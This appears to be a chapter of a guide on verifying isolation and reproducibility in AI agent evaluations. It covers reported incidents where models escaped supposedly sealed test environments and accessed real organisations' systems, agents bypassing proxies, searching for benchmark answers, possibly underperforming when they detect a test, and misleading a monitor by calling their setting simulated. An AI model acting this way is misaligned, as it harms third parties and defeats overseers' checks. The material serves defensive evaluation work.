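| A | 68% | 55% |
| B | 61% | 50% |
| C | 57% | 30% |
| D | 42% | 35% |

All four agents do worse on the live sites, but their order matters more for choosing between them. A and B stay in first and second place, while C and D swap. D solved 14 live tasks and C solved 12, a gap of five percentage points. If D solved eight tasks that C failed, and C solved six that D failed, the formula for paired runs gives a standard error of about nine points. The live sample therefore doesn't show that D is better than C.

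It does give the company a reason to look more closely at C, which fell by 27 points while the others fell by 7 to 13. If the transcripts show that C can't close cookie notices, the company should add more of these notices to the self-hosted site. If C failed because the live sites blocked automated browsers, the company should check whether they blocked the other agents equally often. A larger live sample would be worthwhile only if the choice depended on C.

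## Checking that the isolation held

A running environment can differ from the tester's intended configuration for months without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, looking for models that had got online from environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had reached the internet in six of those runs, across three incidents, and had then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

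The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed the fault for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and found all three incidents by the next day.

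Even that search was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

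Other companies had also used Irregular's environments. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI that a misconfiguration had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, although they had been told in their prompts that they couldn't. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Irregular described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Irregular promised a white paper on containment but doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026.

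Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every internet path before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reviewing the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had instead relied mostly on the configuration itself. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

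### Trying every path before a run

The most direct check is to try to reach a small web server on the public internet from everywhere the agent could send a request. The tester should control the server so that they can check its log for any requests that arrived. An error message inside the sandbox isn't enough to show that the isolation held, because a firewall may let a request out and block only the reply. An agent could then still send information out.

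1. Contact the server from an ordinary machine outside the sandbox. If this fails, the server is down and the other attempts mean nothing.
2. Try to reach the server from inside each container, by name and by numerical address. Every attempt must fail.
3. Look up a made-up name in a domain whose name server the tester runs. No query should arrive there.
4. Try to open a page on the server with every tool the agent has, including tools that run in the harness or on the model provider's machines. These attempts must fail too.
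5. Contact every permitted service, such as the package mirror, from the place where the agent would use it. Every attempt must work.
6. Read the server's log and confirm that it contains only the request from the first step.

Two of the attempts from the agent's container might look like this:

```
curl --max-time 10 https://probe.example.org/agent
curl --max-time 10 --noproxy '*' https://probe.example.org/agent-direct
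```

`curl` requests a web page. The second command ignores the sandbox's proxy settings, as an agent's own program could. Each address ends in a different label, so the tester can tell from the server's log which path was open.

Testing connections from "each container" has to include the machines the agent may take over during the test. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the model got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so a connection attempt from its starting container alone might not have revealed the opening. In another incident, the container had direct internet access, and a single request would have exposed the fault.

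Search tools need a different check. A search that doesn't find the tester's new page proves little, because the provider's index probably won't include it. The tester can instead ask the agent for something that any search engine would return but the model couldn't have learned in training, such as yesterday's football results. Checking the list of tools in the requests the harness sends is even more reliable.

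The permitted services also need checking, because a missing package can lower the score and a broken target can lead the agent to look outside the sandbox. In two of Anthropic's three July incidents, the models went looking on the internet after they had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. Testers can confirm this by running the reference solution in the finished sandbox.

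Anthropic also asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A new container image, a harness update, or a move to another cloud service can reopen a path that was previously closed. The easiest approach is to have the harness make the attempts automatically and stop the evaluation from starting if any of them has the wrong result. It should make them in a throwaway copy of the sandbox so that the agent doesn't find traces of the check.

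The tester should also check that the monitors work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), which covers testing as well as training, includes validating both the monitors and the barriers. One way to test the monitors is to have a scripted agent contact the tester's server during a trial run, through a path the tester has deliberately opened. If the network log, the transcript reviewer or the live monitor misses the contact, the tester has found a weakness before a real agent does. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures too.

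### Searching for gaps from the inside

A fixed list of connection attempts covers only the paths the tester thought of. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before use.

Anthropic asks its partners to check the sandbox with the model they are about to test. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. If the model finds a gap, the tester can close it. Finding no gap doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, because a gap that ten attempts miss may turn up in the next thousand runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

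An agent may also learn a lot without escaping. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes the experiment in which the open-source agent OpenClaw identified AISI and the person running it from ordinary technical settings. Domain names and security certificates contained AISI's name, and a network setting contained an employee's username. One request to the language-model service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained, and the agent used these to work out what the institute had been researching and when.

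AISI tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When AISI put a proxy in front of its internal services to hide their names, the agent bypassed it. The experiment shows that people who know a system well can overlook what is visible from inside it. AISI had prompted the agent to find out as much as it could, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents look for such information while working on something else.

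An agent that recognises a test from such clues might underperform on purpose. If it can reach outside services, it could also include what it has learned in its requests. Before a run, the tester can ask an agent to describe its surroundings and then replace real names with neutral ones. The key for the language-model service should work only for the model under test. But an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test, as AISI points out, so removing everything isn't a complete solution.

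### Network logs

After a run, the tester can check the network log, the transcript and the submitted work. The network log is the easiest to check and the hardest for an agent to distort, because it records connections regardless of what the agent writes about them. It is most useful when all permitted traffic goes through one monitored gateway, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

The tester can automatically compare the destinations in the log with the allowlist. A successful connection to anything off the list is a breach, but a refused attempt is only a possible reason to read the transcript. Missing entries can also be a warning. If an agent installed three packages from the mirror and the log has no record of them, its traffic took a route the log doesn't cover.

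Network monitoring can shorten the delay considerably. In AISI's open-internet incident, it alerted security staff to unusual data transfers three days after the test began, whereas Anthropic took months to find its misconfiguration. Monitoring the agent's actions during the run can be faster still. Anthropic has since added a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into categories, to watch for agents that probe the sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly get online. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

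A score can be invalid even if the network log is clean. The log doesn't record fixes copied from inside the container, searches run on the provider's servers, or any traffic that bypasses the gateway. For an encrypted connection, it may record only the site's name, so the tester can't always tell which page an agent read on a permitted site.

### Reviewing transcripts

Transcripts fill some of these gaps, but they are very long. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.5 billion tokens of model calls from 21,730 runs, about 115,000 per run. Many are repeats, because each call usually includes the earlier conversation, but nobody could read them all. One run in Anthropic's incidents had more than 1,800 actions.

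CAISI therefore has AI models read the transcripts first, and people then confirm what the models find. To develop this method, it started with AI reviewers that were deliberately too sensitive. They might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the flagged runs and gradually narrowed the rules. Starting broad makes sense because staff can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases that the reviewers miss.

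Several models review each transcript independently. During development, their disagreements helped CAISI find unclear rules. CAISI still combines their scores in the finished system because this gives a graded measure of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistake.

The reviewers also receive the intended solution and the result of the run. Without the result, they had trouble telling whether the agent had succeeded. Without the solution, they raised too many false alarms, particularly on hacking challenges, where the secret string can be hidden in many legitimate ways. Cursor's audit withheld the result from its reviewer so that a pass or fail couldn't influence the judgement, but CAISI's experience suggests that the extra information is worth that risk. CAISI also gave its reviewers examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, written separately for each benchmark.

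The reviewers return the numbers of the relevant messages so that the person checking their work can go straight to them. CAISI keeps the human verdicts and uses them to test later versions of the system. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other testers that covers this process from preparing the logs to validating the reviewer. The joint paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs.

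Human review removes false alarms but doesn't catch the breaches that the models miss, because reviewers see only the runs the models flagged. To estimate how many breaches the models miss, the tester has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or plant known breaches and count how many the models flag.

An agent's own writing can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the July incidents, one type missed the case involving Mythos 5 but caught the others. This monitor looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A reviewer is probably harder to mislead when it is asked a factual question, such as whether the agent contacted a public address, than when it is asked whether the agent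 did anything wrong. The first stage of Anthropic's larger scan used roughly this approach.

Log analysis on HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, found a problem that a network check would have missed. HAL covers nine models on nine benchmarks, and the researchers used AI to help analyze the logs from four of those benchmarks. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which a network log could also have revealed. But they also found leaked data in one of the agent harnesses for τ-bench. A firewall would not have stopped this leak because the fault was in the testers' own software. Kapoor and colleagues dropped that harness from their results after spending a significant amount on running it.

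The timing is a good reason to review a small trial batch before running the full test. The analysis covered only four of the nine benchmarks, so agents may have taken similar shortcuts in the other five.

### Comparing submissions with the reference solution

The third check examines what the agent submitted rather than how it worked. A developer at SWE-bench wrote a program that counts how many of a submission's patches contain the reference solution word for word. The program removes comments, ignores files the reference solution didn't change, and checks whether the agent's patch contains every changed block of the reference solution.

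An agent can match the reference solution exactly without having seen it, since a one-line bug may have one obvious fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the average submission matched the reference solution on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of the 500, with a range of 0% to 13%. The benchmark's maintainers decided to ask for an explanation whenever more than 20% of a submission's patches match.

One submission, Honeycomb, was far outside the range, with a rate of 78.7%. Its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, a mistake that did not affect the score. Of the 500 patches that counted, only 16 (3.2%) matched. The developer's best explanation is that someone uploaded the wrong file and that the extra patches accidentally included reference solutions.

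The screen takes little work, and outsiders can run it without the transcripts. But it misses a copied fix if the agent renames one variable. A submission with the usual 34 matches could also contain another 66 copied fixes and still not exceed the 20% threshold. If the agent would have failed all 66 of those tasks without copying, its score would be 13 points too high. A match also doesn't show where the fix came from, because the model may have memorised it in training.

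The comparison is therefore better for choosing which transcripts to read than for judging a submission. A 40-line exact match deserves attention before a one-line match. A tester can then read the transcript to check whether the agent opened the fix or wrote it without seeing a copy.

### How many runs to examine

Suppose a tester reads n randomly chosen runs and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

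(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs, p is about 1%. The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one breach. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, six in 141,006, it is

n ≈ 3/p = 3 × 141,006/6 ≈ 70,500

or about 70,400 without the approximation.

| Runs examined | Highest plausible rate if all are clean | Chance of meeting a breach at Anthropic's rate |
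|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 72% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

The figure of about 70,000 applies to a new series of runs with the same underlying rate. Someone sampling Anthropic's 141,006 runs, without reading any of them twice, would need to read about 55,400 for the same chance of finding at least one of the six. The underlying rate is also uncertain, because four of the six runs came from a single evaluation. The seventh run, from January, can't simply be added to the total because it came from transcripts outside the July review.

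Checking 300 runs can be enough if the tester is worried only about the average score. If fewer than 1% of runs had a breach, breaches can have raised that score by less than one percentage point, which is often smaller than the sampling noise. But rare breaches can still do serious harm. Six runs in 141,006 harmed three organisations, though they would barely change any score. A spot check of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including one of the six, so catching such breaches requires automatic checks on every run.

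The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach. If the reviewer catches a share s of them, the limit becomes about 3/(n × s). An automated judge in Shao and colleagues' study missed 9 of 38 known cases, so it caught about 76%. With that judge, 300 clean results would put the limit at about 1.3%.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a faulty environment. Suppose a tester has 200 environments and runs each one 100 times. One has an open network, and the agent uses it in one of the 100 runs. A random sample of 300 from the 20,000 transcripts has a 1.5% chance of including that run. The tester could instead try to reach their own server once from each environment, which takes 200 attempts and should find the open network before any agent does. A tester who can read only a few transcripts should at least take some from every environment rather than sample from one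 large pool.

An automatic filter that wrongly flags 1% of runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms in 141,006 runs, along with the six real cases. Anthropic's first-stage filter flagged about 2% of the 481 million transcripts, which was still far too many for people to read, so Anthropic needed an AI reviewer between the filter and the staff. Anthropic says it couldn't manually check all of its AI graders' output in the investigation, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in a rate from a single grader.

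The automatic check also has to cover all the runs. Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because it didn't cover the transcripts containing that incident. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of runs the harness started with the number of transcripts and network logs under review.

### What to do with affected runs

When a check finds a breach, the tester should stop all runs that share the faulty environment and save the logs and the container before anything deletes them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening the containment before restarting agents. Earlier runs in the same environment also need checking, including other companies' runs if a partner supplied the environment.

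The tester then has to decide how to score the affected runs. CAISI suggests either discarding them or marking them as failures, and these options change the score in different ways. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once each and passes 350. The tester finds that the agent got outside help in 40 runs, 30 of which passed. After the tester closes the gap and repeats those 40 runs, the agent passes 20 of them.

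| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original results | 350/500 | 70.0% | Too high, because some passes depended on the help |
| Count all 40 as failures | 320/500 | 64.0% | Too low, because the agent could have solved some of them alone |
| Exclude all 40 | 320/460 | 69.6% | Too high if those tasks were harder than the rest |
| Rerun all 40 once, with the gap closed | 340/500 | 68.0% | Little, apart from chance |

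Excluding the runs barely changes the original score here, and it isn't neutral. Gui found that agents tend to look for answers when they get stuck, so the excluded tasks will often be the hard ones. A tester comparing several models should also drop the same tasks for every model.

Counting the runs as failures is reasonable if the prompt forbade outside help and the agent looked for it anyway. The score then measures whether the agent solved the task within the rules. It is harder to justify if the tester left the network open by mistake and stated no rule, because the agent loses points for the tester's error. What the agent obtained also matters, since opening an unrelated page breaches the isolation but may not have affected the result.

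Rerunning is usually the best option if the tester closes the gap first. If the gap stays open and the tester repeats each run until a clean one appears, the clean runs will tend to be those in which the agent didn't get stuck, and the score will be too high. The tester should rerun both the affected passes and the affected failures. If only the passes are rerun, some will fail by bad luck, but no failure can become a pass.

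If a rerun is impossible, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model, 64.0% and 70.0% give a rough range for the score in this example. If a leak affected nearly every run, as with the τ-bench harness, there may be too few clean results to use, and dropping the whole configuration is safer. It is best to choose a treatment before seeing how it changes the ranking, and to apply the same one to every model.

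## Repeating a result and reporting its conditions

Once a tester has dealt with any affected runs, other people should be able to check the score by repeating the test. The grader should give the same verdict whenever it receives the same submission, whereas the agent's score only has to match within sampling error. A tester who repeats everything at once and gets a different score won't know whether the grader or the agent caused the change. It is better to start with the grader:

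1. Re-run the reference solutions and the empty submissions several times each.
2. Re-grade the stored submissions from the original test on another machine.
3. Give the agent a random sample of the tasks again and compare the results with the original ones on the same tasks.

The first two steps usually need no calls to a model, so they cost little, but the original tester must have saved every submission. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which sets tasks in fields such as finance and photography, makes this easier because by default it copies the agent's output out of the virtual machine and scores it outside. One reason the paper gives for this design is that the scoring can be re-run offline on saved runs.

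### Checking the grader

Re-running the reference solutions can reveal serious faults. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) tested its own SWE-bench grader on the known correct patches for 50 tasks. The grader rejected 23, so no agent could have scored above 54%. Most of the faults came from the grader or its setup, and only one came from a test that needed the network.

One pass per task isn't enough, because some tests fail at random. A test that fails 10% of the time will still pass three times in a row 73% of the time.

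*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a grader that met the standard. In its 110 tasks, agents add features to Unreal Engine games, and hidden tests run the game itself. The reference solutions passed all 220 runs, two per task, and re-grading all 1,210 agent submissions reproduced every verdict. But each agent attempted each task only once, so the study didn't measure how much an agent's results vary.

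In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked another group's results from the public archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that score well on SWE-bench Verified. They first reread the saved test logs, without rerunning anything, and got the archived verdict in 5,999 of 6,006 cases. The other seven all came from one task whose list of required tests had since changed.

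The researchers then reran the tests six times on each of 1,929 saved patches. The new verdicts differed from the archived ones for 23 patches, and in each case all six runs matched. Seven of the 23 differences, all on one Django task, disappeared when the researchers repeated the work on a second machine. Six matching runs on one machine therefore didn't show that a verdict would hold on another, so the re-grading should use a different machine. Rebuilding the container images changed another 16 of the 1,929 verdicts, for reasons the researchers couldn't isolate.

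None of this changed which version of the agent came first, because the winner solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87. But a 1% change in verdicts is five tasks out of 500, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents half a percentage point apart.

### Tests that contact outside servers

Nine of the 23 disagreements came from two tasks for Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. The tests for both tasks fetch a web page. The original grader had internet access and Ding and colleagues' grader did not, so the same patches received different verdicts.

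*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, lists nine tasks of this kind among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Four belong to Requests, four to Sphinx and one to the plotting library Matplotlib. Some of their tests send files or login details to httpbin.org, a public site for trying out web requests. Others post text to a sharing site or check that links on live pages still work. Agents solved all nine when the network was open, but every offline attempt timed out, regardless of the patch.

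These graders were never hermetic, even when the agent's sandbox was. On an open network, a correct patch can fail because httpbin.org is down, and the failure looks like the agent's mistake. *Arctic-SWE* dropped the nine tasks, worth 1.8 points, along with eight others, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic repaired the faulty tasks for its later releases and used all 500. Since httpbin is open source, a tester can run a copy inside the grading network and keep the tasks that need it.

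Downloads during grading cause similar problems. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the Laguna coding models, reports that some graders hit request limits at public package registries and had to be patched.

Storing only the packages that the reference solution needs and then cutting off the grader's network can cause correct patches to fail. Ding and colleagues tried this on 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen because their reference solutions change the project's packages. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks, but six of the 15 agent patches that the official grader had accepted failed because they used a package version that the reference solution didn't. All six passed once the researchers supplied the missing versions.

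Those tasks were chosen to be hard, so six in 15 isn't a typical rate. In a broader sample, switching off the grader's network didn't cause it to reject any of the 59 accepted patches that could have been affected, though the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%. A tester who cuts off a grader's network access should therefore run the grader on accepted patches from several models as well as on the reference solutions.

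### What still varies in a sealed environment

Repeating the agent runs is the expensive step, and a small sample is enough to detect only large changes. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 11% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had different results in two identical attempts. At that rate, the formula for paired runs gives a standard error of 3.3 points for 100 repeated tasks, so the two scores could differ by six points by chance. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

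A difference between scores that is too large to be chance may come from the test setup. Gupta and colleagues found that several features of the setup each changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, including the speed of the servers running the model, the number of runs sharing a machine, and the benchmark's limits on memory and time. Most companies publish scores from runs within those limits, but the published scores for Qwen models came from runs without them. A reader who compares these scores may credit Qwen with several points that came from the extra memory and time.

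Grading seems much less sensitive to computing resources than the agent's own work. When Ding and colleagues cut the grader from four processors to a quarter of one, the majority verdict changed for only two of the 1,929 patches. Their tests came from only three projects, and every run had the same amount of memory.

Time limits make a score depend on how busy the model provider is. Suppose an agent has to generate 90,000 tokens to finish a task. At 60 tokens a second this takes 25 minutes, but at 25 tokens a second it takes an hour, so the agent would run out of time under a 50-minute limit. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate computers, points out that providers control the speed, so the tester can't hold it constant. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by limiting tokens instead of minutes.

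Testers also differ in how they treat runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Gupta and colleagues count them as failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, leaves them out. La and colleagues repeat them. Suppose 20 of 500 runs crash and the agent passes 336 of the other 480. The score is 67.2% if the tester counts the crashes as failures and 70.0% if the tester leaves them out. Either rule can be reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one the tester used.

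When an agent uses a hosted model, the harness may not record which version replied. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, the harness OpenCode requested a model called `deepseek-chat` but recorded no model name. A score can also combine the work of two models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 in a configuration that could fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Unless the tester reports how often the fallback occurred, readers can't tell how much each model contributed to the score.

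### What papers disclose

Two reports gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) spent an afternoon trying to explain the gap and couldn't, partly because the two testers had used different harnesses. This led them to check how much benchmark papers disclose. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* scores each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five items (the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures) and averages them.

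Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest at 0.20, and AgentBench scored highest at 0.70. None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by hash, and none reported what the runs cost.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some items could have been scored differently. For example, SWE-bench got zero on the harness item because the original paper didn't use an agent. Treating that item as not applicable would raise SWE-bench's score to 0.25 and barely change the average.

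A bigger limitation is that the audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, several of them years old, rather than the scores companies publish now. Some recent work does better. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives a shortened hash for its code-grading image, and *Audit the Scaffold* pins all its task images by hash.

The audit also has no item for network access, so a paper could get full marks without saying whether its agents were online. CAISI needed this information about other testers' SWE-bench Verified runs and could get it only from their transcripts. CAISI now asks benchmark developers to state in their documentation what access an agent should have. It also encourages testers to publish transcripts, or at least their configuration and review methods if the transcripts are confidential. A tester with private tasks can publish transcripts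 for a representative few.

### A record for one run

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers. They conclude that the harness should write the record automatically, and they supply a template. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) refuse to use a run as evidence if its record is incomplete. Their list of required details includes the harness and grader versions, the image hash and the rule for random seeds. Neither the template nor the list has a separate entry for network access, so the example below adds several. All its values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

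```
run:             2026-11-18, task 417, attempt 2 of 3
benchmark:       example-bench 2.1, 480 of 500 tasks used
model requested: example-model-4, effort high
model returned:  example-model-4-20261102, fallback off
harness:         example-agent, commit 91ab3f2
agent image:     sha256:e83f...
grader image:    sha256:07bc..., commit 7c1e0b4
agent access:    package mirror only
grader access:   none
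allowlist:       packages.internal
mirror date:     2019-03-01, file list sha256:a44d...
provider tools:  web search off, code execution off
resources:       4 CPUs, 16 GiB, 60 minutes, 8 runs per machine
told the agent:  "You can install packages from the local
                 mirror. All other connections will fail."
transcript:      runs/417-2/transcript.json
network log:     runs/417-2/network.log
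access check:    passed, 2026-11-18 08:10
breaches:        none; 2 refused requests to github.com, reviewed
crashed runs:    repeated once, then counted as failures
result:          pass; same verdict on a second machine
```

The harness can fill in nearly all of this automatically, but the entry for breaches needs a reviewer. An entry of "none" means little unless the tester also says what the review covered.

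When there are breaches, the report should estimate how much they could have changed the scores. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) does this for 24,000 coding runs. Agents tried to use the network in 0.6% of the runs and appeared to be looking for the answer in 0.07%. Even if every such search had turned a failure into a pass, no model's score would have risen by more than 0.23 points. That limit covers only answers from the network, not copies left in the container.

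The harness and grader will change over time, so the record also needs their version numbers. Epoch AI publishes a dated list of changes to its SWE-bench Verified setup. After an upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, Epoch retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

### What a signature can add

A reader of such a record still has to trust its author. Signed build provenance reduces the need for that trust. The service that builds a container image writes and signs a statement containing the image's hash, the source files and the build instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for these statements. At its stricter levels, the image's author can't access the signing key, so they can't forge a statement.

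For an agent test, a signed statement would let an outsider confirm that the image came from the published files and that nobody replaced it later. An independent service that ran the whole test could also sign the transcript and the score, which would make the transcript hard to edit afterward.

A signature can't prove that the test was good. If the build instructions copy the fix into the image, the statement will be accurate, but the agent can still read the answer. A signed image also doesn't prove that the network was closed during the run, that a provider's hosted model stayed the same, or that the tester didn't run the benchmark five times and publish only the best result. To prevent such selective reporting, the tester would have to announce the planned runs in advance or have the service publish every run it performs.

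### Judging someone else's score

Few published scores come with a complete record. A missing detail matters only if it could change the conclusion that the reader wants to draw, so the reader should begin with that conclusion:

1. Write down the claim and the size of the difference it depends on.
2. Find out which tasks the tester used, and why any are missing.
3. Identify the model version, its settings and the harness.
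4. Check what the agent and the grader could reach, including search tools on the provider's servers.
5. Look for the resources, the time limit and the rule for crashed runs.
6. Look for evidence that the isolation held.
7. For each gap, estimate how far it could move the score, and compare that with the difference in step 1.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, reports a suitable score to try this on. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code at "xhigh" effort, solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks.

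| Item | What the paper gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 642 of the original 731, with reasons for each type of repair or removal; every reference solution passes and every empty submission fails | Little |
| Model and harness | Opus 5, effort setting, Claude Code 2.1.278, Harbor 0.22.0 | Exact model version and run dates |
| Agent's access | Model provider only, with web tools off and the fix removed from the history | Little |
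| Grader's access | Open network, because 32 tasks download packages during testing | Fixed copies of those packages |
| Resources | 50 minutes per task | Processors, memory and runs per machine |
| Isolation | Re-grading in a clean container, plus searches of patches and transcripts | Opus 5's transcripts, which are not on the list of released files |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 98.4% to 99.8% | Repeated attempts |

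Some of the missing details may be in the released task files, which a reader could check.

There is strong evidence for the most basic claim, that this agent can solve nearly all of these tasks without downloading the fixes. The access rules matter because when Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project under repair. A patch for which Opus 5 had forged a missing package also failed in the clean container. The score is four tasks short of perfect, so more memory or a faster server could hardly raise it, although a setup with fewer resources might lower it.

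The result is weaker evidence that Opus 5 can fix unfamiliar bugs equally well. The projects and their fixes were public before the model was trained, so it may have reproduced some fixes from its training data.

The team also ran Opus 5 on the original tasks and used some of its rejected patches to find faulty tasks, which they repaired or dropped. This audit could favour Opus 5 over models that weren't used in it. The advantage is probably small, though, because engineers reviewed every flagged task, and Claude Fable 5.1, which wasn't used in the audit, scored 99.1%.

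The 0.3-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 amounts to two tasks, which is too few to justify choosing one over the other. The gap to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 97.5%, is larger, at about 12 tasks. A reader could test it with a paired analysis, because the paper's release includes the verdict for every task. But Kimi K3 ran in a different harness, and its score ranged from 96.0% to 97.7% across the three harnesses Dan and colleagues tried. The gap may be real for the two complete agents, but to attribute it to the models, someone would have to run both in the same harness, on machines with the same resources, and publish the dates and exact model versions.
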